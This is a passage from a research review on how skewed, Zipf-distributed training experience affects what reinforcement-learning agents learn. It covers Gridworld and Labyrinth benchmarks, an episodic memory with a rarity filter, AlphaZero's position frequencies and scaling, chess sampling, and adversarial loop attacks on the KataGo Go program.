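Plotting the rare score against α for a fixed length of training would mix two effects, because a steeper distribution also means fewer visits. Plotting success against visits, with a separate line for each α, would be more informative. As with the Labyrinth plot, lines that coincide would mean that skew only delays learning, while a lower line at a higher α would suggest another effect, such as overwriting.

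The number of episodes this experiment needs rises steeply with α. Giving the rarest pair 100 visits takes about 520,000 episodes at α = 1 and 41 million at α = 2. If episodes average 20 steps, simulating those 41 million takes about two days on a single thread, not counting the time to train the network. At α = 3, the simulation would take well over a year.

Majumdar (2023), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information*, came close to producing the α curve. Majumdar adapted the Gridworld into a single ranking of 400 environments, each with its own fixed layout and target, and trained a set of IMPALA policies, each at a different α between 0 and 5. But the paper uses these policies to study how much a learner must lose when the true α differs from the one its prior favors. The learner starts with a prior that favors α near 2.5, receives a sample of environments, and picks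 one policy from the set.

Majumdar measures the loss by multiplying the expected cost at each α by the weight the learner's prior belief gives that α, then taking the largest result. The published figures are lower bounds on this loss for any learner. In these bounds, a learner with five policies to choose from faces a harsher trade-off than one with 50. The cost is zero when the agent reaches the target and equals the number of steps taken when it touches the wrong object, so it is not a failure rate. The bounds also don't measure how often an agent trained at a given α succeeds.

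A recent experiment on language models suggests what a visits curve might look like. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working and the player should switch to another. The models then practised with rewards, making a group of attempts at each puzzle. Before practice began, the researchers calculated the expected number of groups with at least one attempt that switched and won. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning to switch was 10% when this number was about 10, 50% when it was 35, and 90% when it was 80. When switching was too rare for any run to learn it on the normal budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times as much practice, almost exactly as the count predicted.

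The threshold of 35 will not carry over to the Gridworld, since it shifted even with the learning rate and the size of the model. The rarity also differs, because the models rarely tried the right action, whereas a Gridworld agent rarely encounters the situation. But the result suggests counting successes as well as visits, because the agent may learn very little about the right route from a visit that ends at the wrong object.

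It also suggests using many more than three runs. In a subset of 210 runs, the agent learned to switch for none of the nine puzzle rules in 138 runs, for all nine in 53, and for some of them in 19. That pattern arose because switching is a general habit that carries over from one rule to another, whereas memorised routes might be learned one at a time. If each route is also either fully learned or not learned at all in a given run, a map-goal pair with a 50% chance of being learned would have the same result in all three runs a quarter of the time. It would then look either reliably learned or impossible to learn.

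## An episodic memory built to keep rare experiences

An agent could reuse a route it has found only once by recording the episode and looking it up later. Animals seem to keep such records, and Chan and colleagues recommended episodic memory for Zipfian environments based on complementary learning systems, a theory of how animals do this. Fernandes and colleagues then built an episodic memory with a filter meant to fill it with rare experiences. This memory raised the scores, but there is only weak evidence that it helps in the rarest situations.

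### A fast store beside slow learning

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) set out the theory to explain a pattern in amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, wipes out recent memories but spares older ones. In some people the loss reaches back 15 years or more. In two experiments, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience performed at chance when tested on it, while rats damaged later remembered much more.

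McClelland and colleagues propose that the brain first stores an experience in the hippocampus, which can learn it in one go. The hippocampus later reactivates the memory in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and each reactivation changes the connections there a little. The neocortex learns slowly because neural networks can learn what many experiences have in common only in small steps, with different experiences mixed together.

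Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, explain why the slow system is not enough on its own. An animal that encounters a lion at a watering hole should avoid the place after that single encounter. If the slow system made large changes to its connections to learn this at once, it could damage what the animal knew about less threatening animals, which is catastrophic interference again.

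They also suggest that the hippocampus can override the statistics of the environment by replaying surprising, new or rewarding events disproportionately often, so the neocortex trains on a different mix of experiences from the one that occurred. In their example, a child who has met many friendly dogs meets an aggressive one, and extra replay stops the friendly encounters from outweighing the frightening one. But they suggest that in post-traumatic stress disorder, runaway replay lets a single event dominate.

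Some new experiences may not need this help. Rats in one set of experiments took weeks to learn six pairings of a flavour with a food location, but then learned two new pairings in the same arena from a single exposure each. The new memories survived the removal of the hippocampus two days later. Kumaran and colleagues therefore dropped the claim that the neocortex always learns slowly, and now say its speed depends on how well new information fits existing knowledge. By the same reasoning, an agent might quickly learn about a rare object through changes to its weights if the object resembles familiar ones. A separate memory would matter most for arbitrary facts, such as where one object stands on one map.

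### Looking up a past success

Prioritised replay trains the agent again on stored experiences. An agent can also retrieve a stored experience when it has to act, and Chan and colleagues suggest doing this with episodic control.

In its simplest form, episodic control keeps a table of past results. When the agent takes action a in state x and goes on to collect a total reward G, it updates

Q(x, a) ← max(Q(x, a), G)

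so the table holds the best result that ever followed that choice. In a state it has never met, the agent averages the entries for the most similar stored states. It then takes the action with the highest value, so a single success can be enough to make it repeat a route.

Episodic control suits Zipf's Gridworld because nothing varies between two episodes with the same map and target. Where outcomes depend partly on luck, the table records the lucky outcomes and overrates the actions that preceded them. Like prioritised replay, episodic control does not help the agent succeed for the first time. On a version with ten maps and ten objects, an agent that touched objects at random would need about 240,000 episodes on average to find the target of the rarest map-object pair once. Fernandes and colleagues took a different approach and did not compare it with episodic control.

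### Estimating rarity from images

The agent is IMPALA with two extra stores. A "familiarity buffer" holds recent states and estimates how rare each one is, and an episodic memory receives those that look rarest. Fernandes (2024), in *Investigating Building Blocks of Cognition in Realistic Reinforcement Learning Environments*, a master's thesis on the same system, explains that the episodic memory comes from earlier work, so the new part is the filter that selects rare states for it.

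The filter treats an image as probably rare if the network still represents it badly, rather than by counting visits, on the assumption that a network learns to represent common images first. The buffer stores every sixteenth state in each stretch of experience, along with its image, the LSTM's hidden state h, and a list of numbers e that IMPALA's encoder computes from the image. The system then makes an altered copy of the image by adding random noise and blacking out a random rectangle. Fernandes avoided alterations that change colours, because a recoloured view might look like a view from a different episode.

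The encoder turns the altered copy into e′. For image i, the contrastive loss is

ℓ_i = −log [ exp(e_i·e_i′/τ) / ( exp(e_i·e_i′/τ) + Σ_j exp(e_i·e_j/τ) ) ]

where the sum runs over other images and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the network represents an image much like its own altered copy and unlike everything else. Training minimises IMPALA's usual loss plus half of this one.

The system keeps a running average of each image's loss and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1:

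a_i ← 0.97a_i + 0.03ℓ_i

M_i = ½ [ (a_i − ā) / max_j |a_j − ā| + 1 ]

Here ā is the mean of the running averages. An image with an average loss gets M = 0.5, and higher values are meant to indicate greater rarity. Fernandes and colleagues report that using only the latest loss worked less well. But each running average changes slowly, and an image's first loss still has 56% of the weight after 20 rounds of training.

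In a gridworld, the signal could even give common images higher "rarity" scores than rare ones. The method comes from work on imbalanced image collections, where exact duplicates are unusual. In the Gridworld, every episode with a given map and target opens with the same image, and the most common map-target pair accounts for 42% of episodes in the ten-by-ten version. If the comparison images include n exact copies of an image, its loss cannot fall much below log(n + 1), or 2.4 for ten copies, while the loss for a rare image with no copies can fall close to zero. Fernandes and colleagues do not report how many of the selected states came from rare pairs, which would show whether common images were favored.

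### Restoring a hidden state

Every eight rounds, the states with the highest scores move to the episodic memory. In the Gridworld experiments it holds 1,024 states and overwrites the oldest first. Each state has a key,

k = W[e, h] + b

where [e, h] joins the two lists of numbers and the network learns W and b. At every step the agent computes a key from its current image and previous hidden state, finds the 16 nearest keys in memory, and combines the hidden states stored with them:

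r = Σ w_i h_i / Σ w_i, where w_i = 1 / (‖k − k_i‖² + 0.001)

A perfect match gets a weight of 1,000 and a key at distance 1 gets a weight of about 1, so a near-perfect match dominates the result. The LSTM receives r as an extra input.

The hidden state helps determine what the agent does next, so restoring an old one may put the agent back on a route it took before. Unlike episodic control, this memory doesn't record whether the route worked. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the memory keeps only experiences that matter to the task, because training on rewards shapes the hidden states. But the filter chooses states by their image loss alone, so an episode that ended at the wrong object can enter the memory as easily as a successful one.

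It is also unclear how long a rare state stays in memory. In the published settings, 512 states move into memory at a time, which would replace the whole memory every 16 rounds. In the ablations, which vary one setting at a time, the standard number is 16, so a state would last 512 rounds. Longer storage also has a drawback, because the network keeps changing and may no longer use an old hidden state correctly.

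### Scores on three tests

Fernandes and colleagues tested the system in three environments:

- **Gridworld:** ten maps with ten objects each, half the original number of both.
- **3DWorld:** a new first-person version of the same task, with seven maps and five coloured boxes on each. The agent has 200 steps to find the box of the right colour.
- **Labyrinth:** six of the original 30 tasks, three set in rooms and three involving exploration.

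All three use α = 2, although the original Labyrinth uses α = 1. The scores below are percentages, each the median of three runs, and the Labyrinth scores are for the forward order.

| Agent | Gridworld, training | Gridworld, uniform | Gridworld, rare | 3DWorld, uniform | 3DWorld, rare | Labyrinth, uniform | Labyrinth, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 88.3 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 65.6 | 33.3 | 27.9 | 5.0 |
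| + image reconstruction | 90.2 | 45.9 | 0.0 | 68.6 | 37.1 | 31.2 | 8.7 |
| + memory | 92.9 | 51.2 | 25.0 | 74.3 | 42.6 | 45.3 | 23.1 |
| + memory and contrastive loss | 94.8 | 52.3 | 25.1 | 74.4 | 43.0 | 49.3 | 27.5 |
| Full method | 98.5 | 66.3 | 25.2 | 80.1 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 32.2 |

The agents in the bottom two rows both have the memory and the contrastive loss, and differ only in the filter. The first fills its memory with random states from the buffer, and the second with those that score as rarest. The filter raised the uniform score on all three tests, by 14 points in the Gridworld and by five or six in the others. It therefore seems useful, even if it does not work for the reason given. It also raised the rare score by 12.6 points in 3DWorld and 4.7 in the Labyrinth, but by only 0.1 in the Gridworld. In the reversed Labyrinth, the rare score was 4.1 for IMPALA, 18.8 with random states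 in memory, and 25.3 with the filter.

The baseline was weak, however. Fernandes and colleagues trained for 40 million steps, and Chan and colleagues for at least six times as many. In the small Gridworld, IMPALA fell 11.7 points short of a perfect training-weighted score. The 59 least common pairs make up only 2.2% of training, so most of that shortfall must have come from the 41 most common pairs. The memory therefore helped partly by speeding up learning of common situations, and plain IMPALA might have caught up with more training.

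An agent with a different memory, which searches stored chunks of experience, scored 75.9 in Gridworld training and zero on the rare pairs, below plain IMPALA. An agent with a variational autoencoder, another way of learning to reconstruct images, scored only 45.3 in training. Neither had mastered the common pairs, so we can learn little about rarity from their low scores on the rare ones.

Fernandes and colleagues also report that the system beat published IMPALA scores on 32 of 56 Atari games, which have no Zipfian skew, but two of those 32 results are ties at zero. The system averaged 86 points in Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent studied by Fedus and colleagues got stuck at 6,600.

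### One rare pair out of four

The Gridworld's rare test contains only four map-object pairs, because the rarest 20% of ten maps and ten objects is two of each. An agent that has settled on a route for each pair will therefore score about 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. The 25% scored by both the plain memory and the full method is an improvement on zero, but it apparently means that each had learned one pair.

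Shrinking the environments made every rare set small, as these calculations show:

| Environment | Rare set | Frequency of its rarest member |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gridworld | 16 pairs | 1 in 400,000 episodes |
| Ten-by-ten Gridworld | 4 pairs | 1 in 24,000 |
| 3DWorld | 1 or 2 pairs | 1 in 2,700 |
| Original Labyrinth | 6 tasks | 1 in 120 |
| Six-task Labyrinth | 1 task | 1 in 54 |

In the small Labyrinth, the "rare" score comes from a single task, which appears more than twice as often as the rarest task in the original. This task is finding objects when the tasks are in forward order, and collecting good objects when the order is reversed. The score can at least take intermediate values, because these tasks award points. The 3DWorld scores also fall between the steps, which suggests that the agents sometimes reached a rare target by chance. 3DWorld also makes the problem easier by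 displaying the map's number in the corner of the image. Agents cannot tell from the number how common the map is, but it labels the situation, and the original benchmarks provide no such label.

The ablations show how unstable a score based on four pairs is. They cover 14 combinations of settings in the Gridworld. The agent solved none of the rare pairs with five of these combinations, one pair with six, two pairs with two, and three pairs with one. If each pair had the same 23% chance of being learned whatever the settings, the expected counts would be about 4.9, 5.9, 2.7 and 0.5. The results are close to what chance alone would produce, so they give no reason to prefer one setting over another, though a real effect could still be hidden in so few results.

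Chance could also explain the difference from the baseline. If IMPALA had the same 23% chance of learning each pair, and the pairs were independent, the median of its three runs would be zero about 28% of the time. An experiment would need about 15 runs per method to have an 80% probability of detecting a rise from 25% to 50% in the chance of learning a pair.

In a 2022 workshop abstract, Fernandes and colleagues reported that the system beat IMPALA by 50.2% on the rarest situations. In the 2025 paper, its advantage was 25.2 points. If both figures refer to the same four pairs, the difference between them is one pair.

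The uniform score is steadier because it covers 100 pairs, but it also varies. It was 84.4% in the standard ablation setting and 66.3% in the main results. The number of states moved to memory may explain the difference. In the ablations, the uniform score fell from 84.4% to 69.8% as that number rose from 16 to 128, so 66.3% would fit the trend if the main experiment did use 512. In that case, the main results understate how well the system can perform across the whole Gridworld.

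### How far others have used the benchmarks

Fernandes and colleagues used the smaller Gridworld partly because they could not reproduce the original results on 20 maps with their own version of IMPALA. Chan and colleagues had released the environments but not their training code. The thesis argues that the ten-by-ten version is equally challenging because the agent trains with less computing power. Less computing power does make training harder, but it also means the scores can't be compared with the original ones.

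Other researchers have also changed the benchmark, including Majumdar and one of its creators, whose later version has thousands of mazes. All three groups chose the Gridworld, the environment that takes the least compute to run. None repeated the original test, so there is no series of comparable scores to show whether agents are getting better at it.

A public listing of Google DeepMind's *zipfian_environments*, the code for all three environments, showed 28 stars (users' bookmarks) and two forks (copies for further development). The code had not changed for almost four years. The counts suggest that few people use the official version, though they don't include anyone who rebuilt the environments independently.

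### What if the agent always found the right memory?

A memory can fail because it lacks the relevant experience, or because the agent cannot find that experience or cannot use it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, studied the last of these failures by giving agents an "oracle" that automatically supplies a relevant past episode. Lampinen also helped create the Zipfian benchmarks, and co-author McClelland is one of the originators of complementary learning systems theory.

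Latent learning means picking up information that is useless now but may be useful later. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water. When they later returned hungry or thirsty, they went straight to whichever they needed. Lampinen and colleagues argue that learning in weights is rarely latent. An agent that walks past a red sphere on its way to a blue pyramid learns the route to the pyramid, but little in its training pushes it to learn the route to the sphere.

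This could also explain why agents fail on rare targets. In the original Gridworld, the agent may pass the rarest target on the most common map thousands of times while fetching something else. If the weights store little from those encounters, the target's effective frequency is how often the agent has to fetch it, not how often the agent sees it.

To test the idea, Lampinen and colleagues built 3,072 larger mazes based on the Gridworld and sampled them with α = 1. At that setting, the most common maze should make up about 12% of episodes and the rarest about one in 26,000. Each maze has 20 objects, five of which are never targets in training. The agent is IMPALA with reconstruction losses. In each training episode, it pursues five targets in turn in the same maze. With the oracle, it also receives stored memory states from a relevant earlier episode, mixed with some from irrelevant ones.

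The ordinary agent did much worse on the five untrained objects than on the others. Reconstruction losses had trained it to reproduce everything it saw, so attending to the objects was apparently not enough. The oracle improved performance on the untrained objects significantly, but it remained far below performance on the trained ones. Part of the remaining gap may come from outdated memory states, since the network had changed after storing them. The researchers also suggest that using a memory to plan a long series of moves is harder than recalling a single fact. On text tasks, such as answering "Who taught Aristotle?" after training on "Plato taught Aristotle", the oracle almost eliminated the gap.

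The agent also had to learn how to use what it retrieved. The oracle helped little when each episode had only one target, because the agent then got no practice using earlier experience within an episode. It also helped little when there were only 100 mazes. The original Gridworld has one target per episode and 20 maps, so it is poorly suited to learning this skill on both counts. A version with several targets per episode would be a fairer test of episodic memory.

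These results give complementary learning systems theory a second justification. The original argument was that a fast store prevents new learning from overwriting old. Lampinen and colleagues add that a stored episode keeps details that had no use at the time, so the agent can use them later for a different goal. The agent could instead practise possible future goals, which avoids searching for the right memory but requires guessing which goals will matter.

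Neither project has yet shown that an agent can recall what it needs in a rare situation. Fernandes and colleagues use a real retrieval method, nearest-neighbour search, but their tests contain too few rare cases to judge it. Lampinen and colleagues used the oracle to retrieve memories, and they measured success on untrained objects in the most common mazes. Running the same test on the rarest mazes, with and without the oracle, would show how much of the failure there comes from not finding the right memory.

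## AlphaZero: a power law produced by the game tree

Researchers chose the value of α in the environments described so far, but board games produce a Zipfian distribution on their own. AlphaZero, DeepMind's algorithm for learning games such as chess and Go, trains on positions from games it plays against itself. A few of these positions come up constantly, while most hardly ever recur. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, measured this skew in four games and studied how it relates to what networks of different sizes learn.

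### How branching produces the law

In a simple model, a game lasts K turns and offers b moves on each turn. The players move at random, and no two sequences of moves lead to the same position. After t turns there are b^t possible positions, each equally likely. With b = 7, as on an empty Connect Four board, a given position after one move comes up in one game out of 7, and a given position after five moves in one game out of 16,807. If we rank all positions by frequency, the five-move positions occupy ranks 2,801 to 19,607. Each extra move makes positions seven times rarer and seven times more numerous, so frequency is roughly inversely proportional to rank.

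Neumann and Gros prove this for any b. If P(n) is the share of all positions played that belongs to the position of rank n, then

1 / (K[(b − 1)n + b]) ≤ P(n) ≤ b / (K[(b − 1)n + b])

Both limits fall as 1/n for large n, which is Zipf's law with α = 1. Between them, the frequency drops in steps, one for each turn.

The rules of a real game smooth out the steps. Neumann and Gros simulated random play in Connect Four, where players drop discs into columns to line up four, and in Pentago, where they line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. Random play in both games produced a nearly straight power law. Trained AlphaZero agents produced a smoother one, with α between about 0.8 and 1.0. Across all four games, α ranged from 0.75 to 1.05, and agents of different sizes playing the same game had almost identical exponents.

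Human games have a similar skew. *Zipf law in the popularity distribution of chess openings* (Blasius and Tönjes, 2007) found that the popularity of chess openings, pooled across all lengths, follows Zipf's law, and traced this to the branching of the game tree. *Weiqi games as a tree* (2015) reports the same for Go. *The game of go as a complex network* (2011) counted local patterns of stones instead of openings and found an exponent of about 1.06 for both professionals and amateurs. Since random players and self-taught programs also produce the law, human fashion can't be its main cause. But the players decide which openings are most common, so the skew is partly agent-driven.

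### Learning skills in order of frequency

As neural networks get larger, their average error, or loss, often falls as a power of their size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that Zipf's law explains this pattern. They assume that a task consists of many separate skills ("quanta"), each of which a network either has or lacks, and that the network learns the most frequently used skills first.

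Suppose each prediction needs one skill, and that the skill of rank k is needed with probability p(k) = k^(−α)/ζ(α). Here α is greater than 1, and ζ(α) is the sum of k^(−α) over all k. The loss is A on predictions whose skill the network has learned and B on the rest. After the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is

L(n) = A + (B − A) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Replacing the sum by an integral gives

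L(n) ≈ A + (B − A) × n^(1−α) / [(α − 1)ζ(α)]

so the avoidable part of the loss falls as n^(1−α). If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size, and loss falls with size at the same rate. If a skill instead needs a fixed number of examples, D training examples are enough for about D^(1/α) skills, and the avoidable loss falls as D^(−(α−1)/α). *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still builds on this model and adds that repeating the same text creates no new rare skills, so network size and the amount of distinct data jointly limit what a model can learn.

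The two main papers define α differently. Michaud and colleagues write the frequency exponent as α + 1, so their α is one less than the α used here. Neumann and Gros use our α in the power of n but copy the constant in front of it from Michaud and colleagues without converting it. This mistake changes the predicted size of the loss but not how fast it falls.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data with 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 1.4. In each subtask, the network had to classify the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, as odd or even. Networks learned individual subtasks abruptly, roughly from most to least frequent, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rates. So the mechanism can work when the data consist of separate skills.

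The evidence from language models is weaker. In one family of models, loss fell as a power of model size, with an exponent of 0.083, which implies α = 1.083 for the underlying skills. Michaud and colleagues then tried to find the skills directly by grouping 10,000 word predictions according to how each would change the network's weights. The sizes of the groups gave α ≈ 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The predicted rate depends on α − 1, which is about three times larger in the second estimate (0.24 versus 0.083). Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

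### When α is 1 or less

Neumann and Gros mostly measured exponents below 1, where the formula for the loss no longer applies. At these exponents, the frequencies in an infinite list add up to infinity, so the list of skills must be finite, and its length affects the result. The table shows the share of predictions that still need an unlearned skill. It assumes a million skills where α is 0.8 or 1, and an infinite list where α is 1.2.

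| Skills learned | α = 0.8 | α = 1 | α = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 64% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 64% | 32% | 14% |
| 100,000 | 39% | 16% | 9% |

At α = 1.2, each tenfold increase in the number of skills learned divides the unlearned share by about 1.6, which is a power law. At α = 1, each tenfold increase lowers the unlearned share by 16 percentage points, so the loss falls with the logarithm of the number of skills. At α = 0.8, each tenfold increase lowers it by more than the one before: 10, 15 and 25 percentage points, then 39 for learning the rest of the list. The formula n^(1−α) doesn't apply at α = 0.8, where it would predict that loss rises as the network learns more.

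Other researchers have also found that the behaviour changes around α = 1. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantisation model predicts no improvement with size at exactly α = 1, contrary to observation, and proposes an alternative with more realistic exponents. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one. The number of steps needed to train this model with ordinary gradient descent grows with the size of the vocabulary only when α is 1 or less.

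Board positions and skills may have different exponents. Thousands of Connect Four positions call for the same skill, such as blocking an open row of three, so the distribution of skills could be steeper than that of positions. The quantisation model could then still be right about AlphaZero, but the measured exponents do not support its formula. The link between the model and AlphaZero is also incomplete because AlphaZero's known scaling laws concern playing strength, and Neumann and Gros say that no full theory yet connects strength to the frequency of positions. The model's prediction about the order of learning is easier to check.

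### Rarer positions are easier to solve, but the networks predict them worse

AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a value v, its estimate of the final result, along with a probability for each move. A tree search uses both to examine possible continuations and choose a move. Training moves v towards the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, by reducing the value loss (z − v)². The search relies so heavily on v that, as Neumann and Gros note, replacing v with random numbers would make a trained agent play almost at random.

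Connect Four is small enough for a conventional program to solve, so Neumann and Gros could compare v with the true result under perfect play. Larger networks were more accurate overall, but value loss rose with rank, meaning that the networks were less accurate on rarer positions. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with rank, because rare positions tend to occur late, when few moves remain. The networks were therefore most accurate on the positions that take the solver longest.

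In Zipf's Labyrinth, differences in difficulty between tasks could hide or imitate an effect of rarity. In Connect Four, the common positions take longer to solve, so difficulty measured by solving time works against the effect and makes the result more convincing. But solving time may be a poor measure of difficulty for a network, which evaluates a position without looking ahead. It can memorise the value of a nearly empty board after thousands of repetitions, while the value of a nearly full one may depend on a single disc. Still, the comparison establishes that frequent practice can more than make up for a large search tree.

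The loss also rose smoothly, whereas the quantisation model predicts a sudden jump at the last skill the network had the capacity to learn. Neumann and Gros suggest the rise was smooth because positions are not independent skills. Learning about one position helps with similar ones, so a network may evaluate a position well the first time it encounters it.

### Changing the skew with temperature

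A real language has a fixed word distribution, but a game-playing agent's distribution of positions depends on how it chooses moves. AlphaZero chooses move a with probability

π(a) = V(a)^(1/T) / [V(1)^(1/T) + V(2)^(1/T) + …]

where V(a) is the number of times the search examined move a, and T is called the temperature. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost at random. Near zero, it nearly always plays the move that it examined most.

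Neumann and Gros varied the temperature T when testing trained Connect Four agents. Lowering it made games more repetitive, steepened the tail of the distribution, and changed the rate at which playing strength improved with network size. They describe the link between the distribution and this rate as causal because, at temperatures below about 0.5, the distribution changed while the chance of playing an optimal move stayed constant. Worse play at higher temperatures therefore cannot explain the result.

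However, temperature changes more than the slope of the tail. Below T = 0.05, a few frequently repeated games supplied 75–90% of all positions visited. Players at that setting faced far fewer different situations, which could affect their ratings whatever the slope. The researchers changed the temperature only after training, so the agents had learned the same things in every condition. The experiment suggests that the measured benefit of a larger network depends on which positions the test includes. Finding out how skew affects learning would require training agents at different temperatures.

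### Oware and Checkers: larger networks that play worse

In Connect Four and Pentago, players fill an empty board, so the number of possible positions keeps growing for most of the game. Players remove pieces from the board in Checkers and in Oware, an African game of moving seeds between pits and capturing them. The number of possible positions therefore grows and then shrinks, and many games pass through the same few endings. In Checkers, two kings of opposite colours can stand on the 32 dark squares in only 992 ways. In Oware, three seeds can lie in the 12 pits in 364 ways. Neumann and Gros give 1,728, which is the count if identical seeds are treated as different.

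Late positions are therefore unusually common. In Oware, the 163 most frequent positions are all openings, but more than 80% of the less frequent positions come from the end of the game. Each of these endings is rarer than any of those openings, but together they make up a large part of training. If α were 1, positions ranked 164 to 100,000 would supply slightly more training data than the 163 openings.

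In both games, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell, which researchers call inverse scaling. In Oware, the larger networks predicted the results of late positions more accurately and those of early positions less accurately. Accuracy matters more in the opening, where a wrong judgement can lose the game, than near the end, where even a weak agent can find the right move by search. Oware agents trained with different settings became stronger, so these agents had not reached perfect play.

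During training, the largest Oware network's loss on early positions fell at first and later rose again, while its loss on late positions kept falling. This contradicts the quantisation model, in which extra capacity adds rare skills without removing common ones. It also reverses the usual worry about Zipfian environments, because the agent got worse at openings, the situations it encountered most often.

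Neumann and Gros offer an explanation based on how the training targets change. As an agent improves, the typical result from an opening position changes, perhaps from a draw to a win for the first player, but the result for a player with two seeds left usually stays the same. Earlier research found that changing targets can leave parts of a network permanently inactive, which reduces its capacity. A small network, which had learned mostly openings, has to relearn them. A large one already predicts thousands of endings correctly, and it may fail to relearn the openings because doing so would make some of those predictions worse.

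Neumann and Gros call this mechanism hypothetical. They studied only four games, and the two with inverse scaling differ from the others in more than the shape of their trees. In Checkers, endings become common gradually, so their effect is harder to see. Most importantly, removing late turns from Oware's training data did not solve the problem. Neumann and Gros reply that the skills the network overfits may only partly match late positions. This may be true, but it makes the explanation hard to test until someone can identify those skills independently.

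Positions are also an imperfect substitute for skills because the analysis leaves out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the distinct positions in the data. One occurrence is too few to estimate a frequency. A skill that applies to a million of these positions could be among the most practised in the game and still not appear on the curve. Neumann and Gros show that including them changes the results when they group positions by how many more pieces one player has captured than the other.

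### Sampling chess positions evenly

The most direct test of skewed training in board games comes from supervised learning. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to imitate Stockfish, a leading chess program, using positions from human games. They normally removed repeated positions, so that the starting position counted no more than any other. They also compared two 9-million-parameter networks, one trained this way and one trained on the same positions drawn at their natural frequencies.

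| Test | Even sampling | Natural frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 83.3% | 49.9% |
| Stockfish's best move chosen | 63.0% | 48.2% |
| Agreement with Stockfish's ranking of moves (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.259 | 0.192 |

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that even sampling works better because the network sees more varied data. The test positions also contained no repeats, so the bottom two rows correspond to a uniform score and favour the network trained with even sampling. The puzzles are a more independent test, although they too are mostly positions that are rare in ordinary play. The paper gives no training-weighted score, so the network trained on positions at their natural frequencies may have been better in the openings people actually play.

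The gap also seems larger than the skew can explain. After repeats were removed, a set of 1,000 games had about 63 positions per game, and the training set of a million games had about 55. Repeats therefore probably made up less than a quarter of the original positions, and a network trained at natural frequencies would still have spent most of its time on positions that occur only once. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a puzzle counts as solved only if every move is right. Repeated runs with several degrees of skew would show how much of the effect is real.

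A self-play program can spread its experience more evenly across positions by starting some games from positions other than the usual opening. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) describes an earlier method, Go-Exploit, that starts some games from positions drawn evenly from an archive, and criticises it for treating all archived positions alike. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that starts half its games from archived positions, favouring those where the search found several plausible moves but only one was played in the original game. Starting from archived positions requires no list of rare situations, but it requires a simulator that can start from any position, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have.

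### A rare weakness in superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human on average but loses badly in one rare type of position. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an opponent trained to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of games against it at a superhuman setting, although amateurs can beat that opponent. The opponent lures KataGo into forming a loop of stones and then captures the loop. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until a move before the capture. KataGo's developer, David Wu, says such shapes are very rare in its training data, in an undated Go Magic interview titled *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He added them by hand to a small share of practice games, which corrected most of the known errors. But *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially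 Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that a new attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games with another kind of loop. The researchers also trained a version of KataGo that played 18% of its practice games against successive attackers, and the next attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo searched very deeply. A program with a different type of network was vulnerable too, so the researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. Rarity is probably part of the problem, but making loops common in training protected KataGo only against the versions of the attack it had practised against.

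### Rarity, difficulty and importance

These games separate three properties that are easy to treat as one:

| Positions | Frequency | Difficulty | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oware openings | Each very common | Hard to solve by search | Large |
| Oware endings | Each less common, but common as a group | Easy to solve by search | Usually small |
| Loops in Go | Very rare in self-play | Easy for people to learn, hard for the programs | Can decide the game |

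The loops would barely affect a score weighted by training frequency, although an opponent who knows about them can cause one in almost every game. In Oware, a uniform score would give rare positions too much weight. Most distinct positions below the top 163 are endings, so an average over distinct positions would probably favour the larger networks, even though they play worse. Giving rare positions more weight in training could do similar harm by adding practice on endings that a simple search can handle. Attention to rare positions helps with the chess puzzles because each was chosen to have a solution worth finding. Judging whether a low score on rare positions matters requires an estimate of how much harm each failure does, as well as how often it occurs.

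## Fixed datasets: logged experience and robot demonstrations

Many agents must learn from a fixed dataset, such as a car company's years of recorded journeys or a robotics laboratory's few hundred demonstrations. They can't collect more experience of rare situations, whereas a game program can play more of the rare positions it handles badly. The skew in the data is therefore fixed before training starts. It is both environment-driven and agent-driven, because a log depends on which situations arose and on what the earlier driver or robot chose to do.

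### Learning from a log

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of transitions and tries to improve on the behavior that produced them. The main danger is overestimating the value of actions that the data rarely contain. The agent has to extrapolate these values, and *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains that the errors can spread through training because each estimate feeds into others. An online agent would try the action and correct its estimate from the result, which an offline agent can't do.

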